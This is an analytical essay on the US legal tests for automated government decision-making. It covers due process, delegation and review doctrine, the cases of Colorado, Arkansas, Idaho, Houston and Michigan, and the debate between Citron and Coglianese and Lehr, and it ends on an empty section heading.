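# Legal scholars on AI adjudication, administrative law and due process

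## The legal tests that an automated government decision must meet

Government agencies use software to work out who qualifies for welfare, which small firms may bid for public contracts and whom airlines must keep off a flight. Legal scholars have argued for about two decades over whether the law permits this. They disagree about when an agency or a court may let software decide a case rather than just advise the official who decides it. Few of them object to the use of computers in public offices in general.

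In the United States, the legality of an automated government decision depends on a handful of tests, most of which date from between 1908 and 1983. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, observe that administrative law, which governs agencies, rests on the assumption that humans will make the decisions. An inquiry into whether a program may replace an official therefore has to start with what judges have required of officials.

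### One person's case and everyone's rule

In adjudication, an agency or court decides the rights or duties of a particular person, as when it orders an end to one family's food stamps. In rulemaking, an agency makes general rules, usually after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. Two Colorado tax disputes, reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Structure of Administrative Law*, mark the constitutional line between them. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that landowners whom the city charged for paving their street had a right to argue against the charge before it became final, not just to file written objections. In *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Court held that a Denver property owner had no right to a hearing when state boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 percent.

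In his *Bi-Metallic* opinion, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that it is impracticable to give everyone a direct voice in a rule that applies to more than a few people. He thought their power, "immediate or remote, over those who make the rule," protects them instead. A landowner whom the city charges on individual grounds cannot expect much help from the voters. But the landowner knows things about the lot that the city may have got wrong, and a hearing brings them out. The law therefore relies on notice and a hearing to protect people in adjudication, and on public comment and political control in rulemaking.

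The number of parties a rule directly targets does not always determine whether they are entitled to an individual hearing. In *Anaconda v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court refused a trial-type hearing to a copper company that was the only significant source of the pollution a proposed rule would limit, because many other people also had a stake in the rule. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes rulemaking and individual hearings as complementary, because an agency that has settled a policy question in public rulemaking need not reopen it at each person's hearing.

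### How much of a hearing

Procedural due process is the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures, chiefly notice and a chance to be heard, before it takes someone's life, liberty or property. It binds federal agencies through the Fifth Amendment and the states through the Fourteenth. Welfare counts as property for this purpose. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court treated welfare as something the law owes to anyone who qualifies, so officials could not avoid due process by calling it a privilege.

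The case came from New York City. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified first discussed this with the recipient, then recommended termination to a supervisor, who sent the recipient a letter explaining why. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and could submit a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped immediately. Only afterwards could the recipient have a full hearing, with witnesses, and receive back pay if they won.

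The Court accepted the city's notice but rejected the rest of its procedure. Before their payments stopped, recipients had to have the chance to appear before the official who would decide, to speak, and to question the witnesses against them. They could bring a lawyer, though the state did not have to supply one. The decision-maker had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the decision under review, and had to rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. The decision-maker also had to give reasons, though these could be short.

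Justice William Brennan defended these requirements by arguing that a welfare recipient whom the city wrongly cuts off loses "the very means by which to live while he waits." He also argued that letters could not replace speech, because most recipients lacked the schooling to write effectively, they could not adjust a letter to what the official seemed to find important, and many of these disputes turned on whether somebody was telling the truth. Justice Hugo Black dissented, writing that no one could tell from the majority's weighing of interests "what tomorrow's balance will be," and that governments would now have to keep paying people who had no right to the money and could never repay it.

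The U.S. Supreme Court set out its balancing test six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him explaining why it believed his disability had ended. He disputed this in writing, but the agency did not change its view, and his benefits stopped before he could have an oral hearing. Two lower courts, relying on *Goldberg*, ruled that the hearing should have come first, but the Supreme Court reversed them.

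Justice Lewis Powell's opinion contains what lawyers now call the *Mathews* test. A court weighs three things:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that more procedure would cost.

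Powell drew these factors from earlier cases, *Goldberg* among them, and the opinion compares the two benefit programs at almost every step.

The private interest was greater for welfare recipients, who had nothing else. Disability benefits did not depend on need, and a disabled worker might have savings, a spouse's earnings or a claim on other public aid. Powell admitted that one could overstate this difference, because workers qualified only if they were unable to do any substantial work, and the wait from the last payment to a decision after a hearing was more than a year.

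The programs differed more in their risk of error. Disability decisions depended mostly on medical reports, and doctors communicate well in writing. Eldridge's representative could read the whole file, and Eldridge could answer the agency's tentative findings before it acted, so an oral hearing was unlikely to correct many errors. Groups supporting him pointed out that officials had reversed 58.6 percent of the reconsideration decisions that claimants appealed. The government calculated reversals as a share of all terminations and got 3.3 percent. Powell treated the figures as relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal.

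The government's interest was in avoiding the costs of holding more hearings and of paying ineligible people while they waited for one. In *Goldberg*, the Court had found that the same costs did not outweigh a destitute person's need. Here, the need was smaller and hearings on demand would have improved accuracy less, so the costs helped justify not requiring them. Powell wrote that cost alone could not decide the matter, but that money spent on the undeserving might in the end come from the deserving.

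Parts of the opinion favor an agency that wants to automate. Powell told courts to give substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who run a program. He also wrote that the rules of due process depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions." An agency can address that standard with statistics on its software's accuracy, though overall accuracy does little to reassure a claimant whose circumstances are unusual. But the test also directs judges to consider what a decision depends on, and an agency can more easily defend a program that compares an income figure with a limit than one that estimates whether a claimant is lying. Citron considers the whole test poorly suited to software, because one expensive examination of a system could correct a great many wrong decisions.

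### Who holds the power, and how they use it

Due process protects the person affected by a decision, while the nondelegation doctrine concerns the source of an agency's power. Congress may give an agency power only with an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, which means making clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court kept this test by a six-to-three majority and upheld a program of telephone and internet subsidies. A commentary on the law blog Notice & Comment suggests that the justices left the test alone because they had already curbed agencies by other means. Coglianese and Lehr argue that government use of algorithms can satisfy the test.

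Courts review government power more strictly when a private party holds it. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. In 1940 it upheld a law that let coal boards propose prices, which an agency could approve, reject or change. The 2025 ruling applied the same distinction and upheld a private company's role in estimating the subsidy fund's costs because the agency makes the final decision.

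Courts use arbitrary-and-capricious review to assess the quality of an agency's reasoning. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (U.S. Code, *Scope of review*) requires them to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion," and in practice they check that the agency reasoned through the relevant factors to reach its decision. Nicholas Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that judges can do this even in fields they barely understand, because they can check that an agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, not ones it made up afterwards, without ruling on whether its answer was correct.

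The standard covers individual decisions as well as rules. In April 2025, the Supreme Court held unanimously that an appeals court had wrongly set aside, as arbitrary, the agency's refusals to let companies market new e-cigarette products, according to SCOTUSblog's page on *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. The Act applies only to federal agencies, so a person challenging a decision by a state welfare office or a court has to rely on due process and state law.

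### What an outsider can inspect

To apply any of these tests, a judge or hearing officer must be able to find out how the decision was made. How much they can find out depends on the kind of software.

In a rule-based system, programmers write out the rules, such as refusing a claim if the household's income exceeds the limit. An auditor can compare the code with the regulation line by line. If the system also keeps an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules it applied at each step, the auditor can retrace a single person's case. Large systems contain so many rules that this work is slow and needs a specialist, but the specialist can still find the rule behind a refusal.

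A machine-learning system derives its decision pattern from past cases, without anyone writing it out. Suppose an agency has 100,000 closed disability files. A fitting procedure adjusts numerical weights until the system's predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible, and the agency then runs new files through the system. An auditor can examine the old files, the list of inputs, the outcome the designers chose to predict, and the error rate on files they held back from the fitting. If there are only a dozen weights, the auditor can also see how much each input counted. But when there are millions, no single weight corresponds to anything in the regulation, and the practical way to study one refusal is to change a fact in the file, run it again and see whether the result changes.

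Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on huge quantities of text to produce more text. An official can give one a claimant's file and the regulation and ask for a decision with reasons. The agency can store the instructions, the documents and the answer, which reads much like a human official's. But the model generates the stated reasons as text, and they may omit what produced the result. The same file can also yield a different answer on a second run, and a vendor may keep the model's weights and training data secret.

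The system that produces the most readable explanations is also the one whose explanations are hardest to verify, which is awkward for a court that wants an agency's true reasons. Human officials also give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning, and Caputo thinks that tools for examining a model's internal workings, or for monitoring its step-by-step reasoning, could eventually give courts more assurance than they get from human agencies.

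### Advice and decision

Software decides a case, rather than advising on it, when its output takes effect without any action by an official. Citron's example of advice is Florida's benefits system as it stood in 2008, in which the program recommended whether a person qualified and for how much, and a caseworker finalized the result. Citron reports that systems elsewhere ended people's Medicaid or food stamps with no human decision. Some arrangements fit neither description well. One example is a program that picks out parents who seem to owe child support and directs the agency to file proceedings against them. The program chooses the defendants, though a court may still rule on the debt.

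How much the official must do is harder to determine. In the 2025 subsidy case, the challengers complained that the agency rubber-stamped the private company's figures. Justice Elena Kagan answered that it did not matter how often the agency revised the figures. It was enough that they could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given." The ruling concerned a company, but if courts applied its reasoning to computer programs, an official who approved every recommendation would keep the agency within the limits on delegation. However, the claimant's right to a hearing under *Goldberg* requires a decision based on the evidence from that hearing, and it is hard to see how an official who approves results without reading them could provide one.

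American judges ask whether the procedure was adequate for what the person stood to lose, and the absence of a human does not by itself settle that question. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead starts by restricting fully automated decisions and then makes exceptions.

Three positions have developed from these starting points. Citron argues that automation defeats existing safeguards and that government needs new ones. Coglianese and Lehr argue that American law can already accommodate decisions by machine learning. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that some decisions require a human decision-maker, and Article 22 imposes a different form of that requirement.

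## Citron's case that automation defeats existing safeguards

American law gives people a hearing when an agency decides their own case, and a chance to comment when it makes a rule for everyone. Citron argues that benefits software does both at once and escapes both procedures. Programmers write rules into the software without public comment, the software applies them to thousands of people, and a hearing about one person's benefits seldom reveals a faulty rule.

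### How programmers make policy

Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System. The state launched it in September 2004 to work out who qualified for food stamps, welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. State programmers entered the eligibility rules in tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the software that applied them. By April 2007, she reports, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. Her count comes from the state's notes on corrections to the tables, so it leaves out errors that nobody had yet found.

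One of these rules denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorized. Another cut off food stamps to people with past drug problems, in violation of state law. Other rules wrongly granted benefits, such as one that gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Colorado's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5 percent.

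Citron thinks such mistakes are likely wherever programmers translate law into code. Few programmers know benefits law, and yes-or-no questions are the easiest to code. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might well code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Officials can also simplify the policy itself, as in Massachusetts, where technology staff talked them out of benefits policies that would have been expensive to automate.

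Citron argues that when an agency codes a rule wrongly, in law it has made a new rule without the required public comment. Courts look at what an agency does as well as what it calls its policy. One appeals court found that an agency had turned a policy statement into a binding rule by following it in about 292 of 300 cases, and Colorado's software applied its errors far more consistently.

Calling a typing mistake a policy still seems odd, and Citron accepts that agencies can correct many errors without public comment. A better example of hers is a question for caseworkers in the Colorado system about whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar." No federal or state policy called for the question, so somebody had added their own test. Citron would also extend the nondelegation doctrine to the power agencies give programmers. This is the least promising part of her argument in court because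 the Supreme Court has set a low bar for delegations since 1935.

### Why a hearing may not catch the error

Citron imagines a 60-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, which could increase her food stamps. A caseworker enters her details, and the automated system classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have recorded the stay with her sister incorrectly, or a programmer may have excluded anyone who has stayed with relatives from the definition of homeless. The answer to a question about begging may also have affected the result.

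The woman needs a hearing if the caseworker got the facts wrong, but if the rule is wrong, the public should have had a chance to comment on it. She cannot tell which happened, because the system's designers chose not to include an audit trail.

Recipients would have had to guess from the notices what case they were supposed to answer. Some notices gave no reason beyond the words "Eligibility Denied," and one family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months.

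A claimant who does get a hearing may face an official who trusts the computer. The law disqualifies hearing officers who have a personal stake in a case, but it has no similar rule for automation bias. Citron cites research in which people using automated systems looked less hard for contrary information and relied on the output even when they suspected a malfunction. Caseworkers in Colorado, Texas and California reviewed their systems' results before finalizing them, but many wrong decisions still went out. She concludes that software that only recommends decisions differs little in practice from software that makes them.

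The Colorado evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Caseworkers knew the system was unreliable and entered fictitious data to get around its errors. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. Some of the wrong decisions may have come from staff who distrusted the software but had no easy way to overrule it.

The federal No Fly program, which compares travelers' names with a list of suspected terrorists, gave people even less information, because the government would not tell them whether they were on the list. More than half of the tens of thousands of matches that reached the government's screening center between 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications. Citron adds that officials would probably study the algorithm if it missed a terrorist but not if it stopped a four-year-old, so corrections would tend to reduce missed terrorists rather than mistaken matches.

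### The cost of checking the code

An expert who could read the code might persuade a skeptical hearing officer. But courts also consider cost under the *Mathews* test, and Citron expects them to find experts too expensive.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a coding error takes $600 a year in food stamps from each of 5,000 people, and that an expert review of the code costs $150,000. If one of them asks for the review, a judge who considers only that person's case compares $600 with $150,000 and refuses, even if the expert is certain to find the error. But the 5,000 people together lose $3 million a year, which is 20 times the cost of the review. Even if the expert had only a one-in-ten chance of finding the error, the expected saving would be $300,000 in the first year.

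In general, a review is worth its cost when *p × N × L* is greater than *F*, where *p* is the chance that it finds the error, *N* is the number of people affected, *L* is the loss to each and *F* is the cost of the review. The government pays for an ordinary hearing again in every case, so a hearing that costs *c* is worthwhile when *p × L* is greater than *c*, however many people are affected. For ordinary hearings, Citron cites *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), in which the Supreme Court refused full hearings to nine suspended students, partly because schools would otherwise have had to hold one for every suspension.

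The wording of *Mathews* allows a judge to add up the benefits to everyone. The opinion refers to the generality of cases, and Citron proposes keeping the test but recalculating it. The harder problem is that nobody knows *N* before the review. A claimant with one unexplained notice can hardly prove that 5,000 other people have the same complaint.

Another precedent could block such claims altogether. In *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), prison guards had negligently lost a prisoner's mail-order goods. The Supreme Court held that he could only seek compensation afterwards, because the state could not have foreseen the loss. Citron answers that agencies know software contains mistakes and control how they use it, so they can provide a procedure before a loss occurs.

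### What Citron would require

Citron argues that agencies should first decide what to leave to people. She would not automate a policy under which an official "may" do something, or one that lets a claimant plead unusual circumstances. Software can still help by listing the relevant factors and requiring the official to record reasons. She prefers automation where consistency matters more than discretion, or where human prejudice is a greater danger than automation bias.

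Citron argues that automated systems should keep an audit trail showing every rule they applied and who entered each fact. She also argues that agencies should teach hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. She cites evidence that people with this training examine a system's suggestions more closely.

Citron would have vendors publish their source code, with exceptions for programs such as No Fly, to replace some of the public scrutiny that rulemaking provides. Texas had refused to release the design of its benefits system, arguing that it would expose confidential client information. Citron replies that the eligibility rules contain no client information. She also wants independent policy experts to write test cases with known correct answers, and agencies to run them before launch, during rollout and whenever policy changes.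 She admits that tests are an imperfect substitute for public comment, and suggests review boards on which members of the public could comment on a system's design.

Publishing the code would reveal much less about a large machine-learning system than about a rule-based one, though test cases and a record of the inputs would still be useful.

Thirteen years later, *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) turned from the rights of claimants to the justification for having agencies at all. Legislatures give agencies power because they are supposed to have expertise and respond flexibly to complicated problems. An agency that buys a system its own staff cannot explain gives up some of that expertise and flexibility. Calo and Citron would keep both agencies and software, but they want agencies to choose tools that add to their expertise. This is a serious political criticism,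 but a claimant would struggle to use it in court because the intelligible-principle test concerns the guidance in the statute, not the competence of the agency's staff.

### What happened in court

Arkansas provides the clearest support for Citron's argument about rulemaking. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm, instead of nurses, to assess how much home care disabled Medicaid recipients needed. Calo and Citron report that the algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems," and that officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked. Recipients sued in federal and state court. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the system because the agency had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. A trial judge made the ban permanent in 2018.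 Because the rulings rested on the lack of notice rather than the algorithm's quality, the agency was free to try again after proper notice and comment.

Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for disabled adults and cut many people's support without a meaningful explanation. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that the state had violated due process because the formula was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily and the state had not given them a fair way to challenge the result. The state later agreed in a settlement to replace the formula.

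Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse nearly 40,000 applicants of fraud, with an error rate of 93 percent, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025). Claimants sued because the state had taken their wages and tax refunds without adequate notice or a hearing. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for violations of its constitution's due process clause. The state then settled for $20 million, years after the accusations.

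*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* tested whether people can challenge a score they cannot check. The school district rated teachers by the growth in their students' test scores, using a statistical model from the software company SAS. It aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which did not verify the teachers' scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce those scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

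The district also refused to correct individual scores promptly, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which could have changed everybody else's results. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith found the possible effect on other teachers' scores more worrying than the cost, because it meant a teacher could not verify one score without the data behind all of them.

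Smith relied on a 1982 case in which an appeals court overturned the dismissal of two air traffic controllers because they could not retest the urine samples used as evidence against them. He agreed that due process likewise required giving teachers a chance to test their scores. SAS could keep its secrets, but the proper remedy was then to overturn the district's policy. He did not weigh the cost of an expert review against one teacher's job, which is the comparison Citron had feared a court would make.

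The teachers did not win a final judgment, however. The district had asked Smith to reject all their claims without a trial. He let the procedural due process claim proceed and ruled for the district on everything else. The teachers had also argued that the scores were irrational. Education Week (2017) describes their complaint that the method put teachers of English learners and high-achieving students at a disadvantage. Smith answered that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools."

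The two sides then settled. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, the teachers' national union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The district also paid $237,000 in legal fees and expenses. Few people who have lost food stamps could afford to bring a case on that scale.

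In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's prison sentence even though the judge had considered a risk score produced by a secret method. The score came from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret. The court reasoned that the score was only one factor and had not determined the sentence. It also required future reports to sentencing judges to include written warnings about the program's limits, which resembles Citron's proposal for hearing officers.

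The Houston district similarly argued that a hearing officer could give the score whatever weight they liked. Smith did not believe it, because the district's own policies treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. If automation bias is as strong as Citron thinks, the protection in *Loomis* is weak too, since a judge may rely on a score more than they realize.

Courts in Arkansas, Idaho and Houston found ways to help people under existing law, which counts against Citron's claim that twentieth-century procedures cannot repair the damage. But that help came through lawsuits on behalf of groups, not the individual hearings that due process promises. Ho and colleagues argue that a few plaintiffs cannot police systems that decide so many cases.

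### Garrett's narrower diagnosis

The law professor Brandon Garrett has more confidence in existing law than Citron does. His article *Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process* (2025) argues that the Constitution requires adequate notice and a real chance to respond, whether a person or an AI system makes the decision. A "black box" system, which does not reveal how it reached its result, cannot provide that notice. Garrett wants governments to use "glass box" or interpretable systems, which show the factors they used and the weight of each, and to test them under realistic conditions. Judges could then apply the *Mathews* test with evidence about how often the system is wrong.

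Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) describes one of his examples, the case of Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested for robbery after a facial recognition match. Arteaga won an appeal seeking information about the system, but spent nearly four years in jail before trial.

If Garrett is right that interpretable systems perform as well as opaque ones, an agency gains little by buying an opaque one, and the government's side of the *Mathews* balance looks weak. His claim is easier to accept for a benefits formula with a dozen inputs than for facial recognition, which works from thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually.

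### Bad software or automation itself

A defender of automation could answer that these examples show only the effects of governments buying bad software, and that several involved hand-written rules rather than machine learning. EDS failed to test Colorado's system for mistakes in the coded policy, and the state tried it in a few counties for just 20 days before using it statewide. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, expects automation to serve the values of administrative law "when responsibly implemented." Citron partly agrees, writing that automation could remove persistent human errors and make decisions more consistent.

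Her best reply is that existing law does too little to make agencies implement software responsibly. A contractor trying to submit the lowest bid has reason to leave out testing and audit trails. People noticed Colorado's failure because it was so large, but a system with only a few wrong rules could apply them for years. Even then, Colorado took almost two years to correct the rule about cancer patients after a newspaper reported the problem.

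The problem also arises in systems that do not use hand-written rules, such as the statistical model that produced the Houston scores. In *The Automated Administrative State*, a 2019 essay with the same main title as their later article, Citron and Calo warn that deep learning is even harder to scrutinize. Rane (2025) adds in *Position* that people often do not know an AI system is involved in a decision about them.

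Machine learning changes Citron's argument about rulemaking, because there may be no written rule for a programmer to mistranslate. Somebody still chooses the training data and the outcome to predict, though, usually without public comment. Machine learning also strengthens her argument about notice and hearings, because an audit trail can record every input to an opaque model and still not give the claimant a reason they can dispute.

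## Coglianese and Lehr's case that existing law permits automation

Coglianese and Lehr accept that nobody can explain in ordinary terms why a machine-learning system produced a particular result, but they deny that American law requires such an explanation. They argue that a federal agency can satisfy the main constitutional and administrative doctrines if it tests its system, discloses enough of the design and keeps officials in charge of the goals.

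### Deciding a case and choosing a rule

Coglianese and Lehr argue that many government uses of machine learning raise no serious legal question. Courts leave agencies free to decide where to send inspectors, and an agency that may pick sites by flipping a coin may also use an algorithm. An official may also treat a prediction as one piece of evidence among several. Legal difficulties arise when the software's output determines something that a court can review.

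"Adjudicating by algorithm," as Coglianese and Lehr call it, needs only a prediction and a threshold. In their example, a pipeline regulator's system reads data from remote sensors, estimates the risk that a section of pipe will fail, and orders the operator to shut it down if the risk is too high, with no official acting before the order takes effect.

"Rulemaking by robot" is harder, because a rule-maker has to estimate what effects a rule would cause, and machine learning only predicts outcomes without establishing their causes. Coglianese and Lehr imagine the federal workplace safety agency running a simulation. Officials write several candidate rules and set a numerical goal. Simulated employers learn which response to each rule earns them the most profit, and the program picks the rule whose simulated results score highest. This works only if officials understand an industry well enough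 to simulate it, since there is no data on untried rules. Their example of a system already in use is much simpler, a program that sets the traffic lights in Los Angeles. They expected people to keep making the most important regulatory choices, which involve value judgments that officials cannot reduce to a formula.

### Delegation after *Consumers' Research*

A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a formula for the quantity it should maximize or minimize. Coglianese and Lehr argue that this requirement helps the system pass the intelligible-principle test. Courts have upheld statutes that told agencies only to act in the "public interest," so a goal precise enough for a computer should pass easily.

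Congress must supply the intelligible principle, so Coglianese and Lehr's argument works best for a future statute that expressly authorizes an algorithm and states its goals. They admit that an agency is more likely to adopt an algorithm under an old statute that does not mention algorithms. If that statute lacks an intelligible principle, the agency's code cannot supply one, because the Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by limiting its own power. This seldom matters in practice, since almost every statute passes the intelligible-principle test.

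Courts are stricter about delegating government power to private parties, partly because companies have interests of their own. Coglianese and Lehr answer that an algorithm has none. It optimizes for the objective officials gave it, they say, and officials can reject its output or switch it off. They compare the algorithm to a food inspector's thermometer. The comparison fits a program that measures something, but a program that decides who gets paid also requires someone to choose how many wrongful refusals are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful payment, and a vendor may make that choice.

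*Consumers' Research* slightly strengthens this constitutional argument, because the Court kept the lenient test and accepted even routine agency approval of a private company's figures. The ruling does not cover the pipeline system, whose orders take effect without any approval. For that system, Coglianese and Lehr have to rely on officials' power to change it afterwards.

Another ruling, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), weakens their case more. They expected judges to accept an agency's reasonable view that an ambiguous statute allowed it to use machine learning, as the *Chevron* doctrine had required since 1984. They warned that the doctrine might change, and the Court has now abandoned it. If a statute requires "the Secretary" to determine something, judges now decide for themselves whether a program may do it.

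### Race and sex as inputs

The federal government violates equal protection only if it intends to discriminate, so unequal results alone are not enough. But courts review a decision much more strictly if it openly classifies people by race. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a university admissions system that gave 20 points to every applicant from certain minority groups.

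Coglianese and Lehr argue that an algorithm with race among its inputs usually does not consistently help or hurt people of a given race, because it can combine race with hundreds of other facts. Including race may also make predictions more accurate for a small group, because a single pattern fitted to everyone mostly follows the majority. They add that an agency that adjusts its system to even out the results might be discriminating unlawfully.

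This is the riskiest part of their case, and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard gives agencies good reason not to test it. They also call unequal impact perhaps the most acute policy concern and urge agencies to reduce it even where the Constitution does not require it.

### How much error due process allows

Coglianese and Lehr apply the *Mathews* test and treat the private interest as the same whether a person or an algorithm decides. The government's interest favors automation because it saves money in large programs. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the risk of error, which an agency can estimate by running its system on past cases.

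Coglianese and Lehr looked for a set limit on the error rates that courts accept and did not find one. Judges have accepted rates of 3.3 and 4.4 percent and rejected rates of around 50 percent. Between those, they have called 11.67 percent a high risk, 18.96 percent a slight one and 30 percent very high. Coglianese and Lehr conclude that a system with an error rate below 5 percent would probably be safe.

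Even that comparison is unreliable, because courts usually count reversals on appeal, and many people with good cases never appeal. Suppose officials end 10,000 people's benefits, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 300 people appeal and win, the reversal rate is 3 percent, although the true error rate is 10 percent. An algorithm that made 600 mistakes in the same cases would be more accurate, but its tested error rate of 6 percent would look twice as bad. Coglianese and Lehr suggest a trial period in which people can appeal before the algorithm's decisions take effect, so that the agency has reversal rates for both the officials and the algorithm.

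Coglianese and Lehr concede that *Goldberg* may still rule out machine learning in state welfare cases, where recipients have a right to appear before the person who decides. They also concede that few claimants, lawyers or hearing officers could question a statistical model effectively. They would have independent experts examine the system instead, most likely during a public rulemaking before the agency uses it. Citron proposes something similar, but Coglianese and Lehr think existing procedures can provide it.

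### How often people and programs get it wrong

In a 2021 article, Coglianese goes beyond the claim that automation is lawful, arguing that algorithms might serve the aims of administrative law better than officials do because they could be more accurate and follow the goals of elected institutions more faithfully. He concedes that an automated state could lack empathy, but warns readers not to overstate how much empathy bureaucracies show now. Coglianese and Lehr had already noted that people see government as more legitimate when it treats them with understanding.

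The record of human officials gives this argument some force. Ho and colleagues cite federal figures showing that in 2023 states decided nearly half of food-assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. Because that share includes faulty notices, it does not mean that half of the families refused help qualified for it. In Missouri, a federal court ordered monitoring of a food-assistance agency so short of staff that applicants lost benefits because they could not get through for a required interview.

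Automated systems do not have a clearly better record. California stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a vendor's software had marked as possibly fraudulent, and about 600,000 of them were legitimate.

Wisconsin's unemployment agency took a more cautious approach. In late 2020 it began using a model, trained on past decisions, to clear claims that staff had put on hold. The model could release a claim for payment or leave it for a person, but it could not refuse a claim. An official later said that the model "made no mistakes." State auditors reported projected weekly error rates of between 5.5 and 26.8 percent over six months, and found that the agency had no proper procedure for monitoring accuracy after the initial tests.

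Those tests compared the model's predictions with what staff had decided. If staff had wrongly refused a claim, the tests would have counted the model's approval of it as an error. Under a federal measure, 29 to 33 percent of decisions are faulty, but the faults include poor explanations, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether the model or the staff did better.

Ho and colleagues also tested state chatbots for people seeking unemployment benefits. They found chatbots in 25 states and asked each one three questions of increasing difficulty. Fourteen gave a helpful answer on how to file a claim, eight on which documents to bring, and six on whether someone who quit because of ill health could qualify. New York's chatbot, which had won an award for innovation, could not answer any of the three questions.

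Chatbots in five states appeared to use generative AI, which composes new answers instead of choosing from prepared ones. These chatbots did better on the three questions, so the researchers gave them 11 harder ones.

| State | Correct | Wrong, contradictory or unverifiable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Mississippi | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Florida | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 3 |
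| South Dakota | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The chatbots answered general questions about eligibility well but made mistakes with dates and arithmetic. Florida's chatbot gave the correct formula, under which a claimant needed $4,500, but then said that $7,000 was too little. Eleven questions are too few to rank the states, and a chatbot gives advice rather than deciding claims. But someone can lose benefits by following bad advice, because courts almost never hold the government to what its staff wrongly told a claimant. Ho and colleagues expect courts to treat chatbots' advice the same way.

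The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shows that a government can measure the quality of its advice. It began offering telephone help in 1974. Congress's auditors later placed test calls and found that 87 percent of the answers were correct. In 1987, after improving their questions and sampling, they found 38 percent wrong or incomplete. The IRS disputed their methods and set up its own program of test calls the next year. By 2023 it was reporting 90.4 percent accuracy on tax law questions.

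The IRS also tried out software that told staff which questions to ask callers. Accuracy seemed to improve by 21 percent, but auditors pointed out that the agency had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further money until the IRS tested it more. Checking how staff use software would also be useful wherever an agency claims that a human reviews its software's recommendations.

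### Whether agencies must test before they automate

Ho and colleagues argue that adopting AI for benefits decisions without evaluating it is probably unlawful. An agency that does not know its system's error rate cannot carry out the balancing that *Mathews* requires. It may also be acting arbitrarily, because it has ignored an important aspect of the problem.

This requires the "adequate validation" that Coglianese and Lehr only assume. Their defense of automation depends on that validation, and without it they could point a court to little besides the money saved. Ho and colleagues would also measure more than accuracy, because due process protects dignity and public trust too.

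It is less certain that judges would enforce such a duty. In 1978 the Supreme Court barred them from making agencies follow more rulemaking procedures than the Administrative Procedure Act requires. In *Mathews* itself, the Court told judges to respect officials' good-faith view of their own procedures. In the federal case over Michigan's fraud system, an appeals court held that the supervisors were immune from the suit because they had not violated clearly established law. The argument is strongest against a system that cuts off payments and weakest against a chatbot.

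### When software writes the reasons

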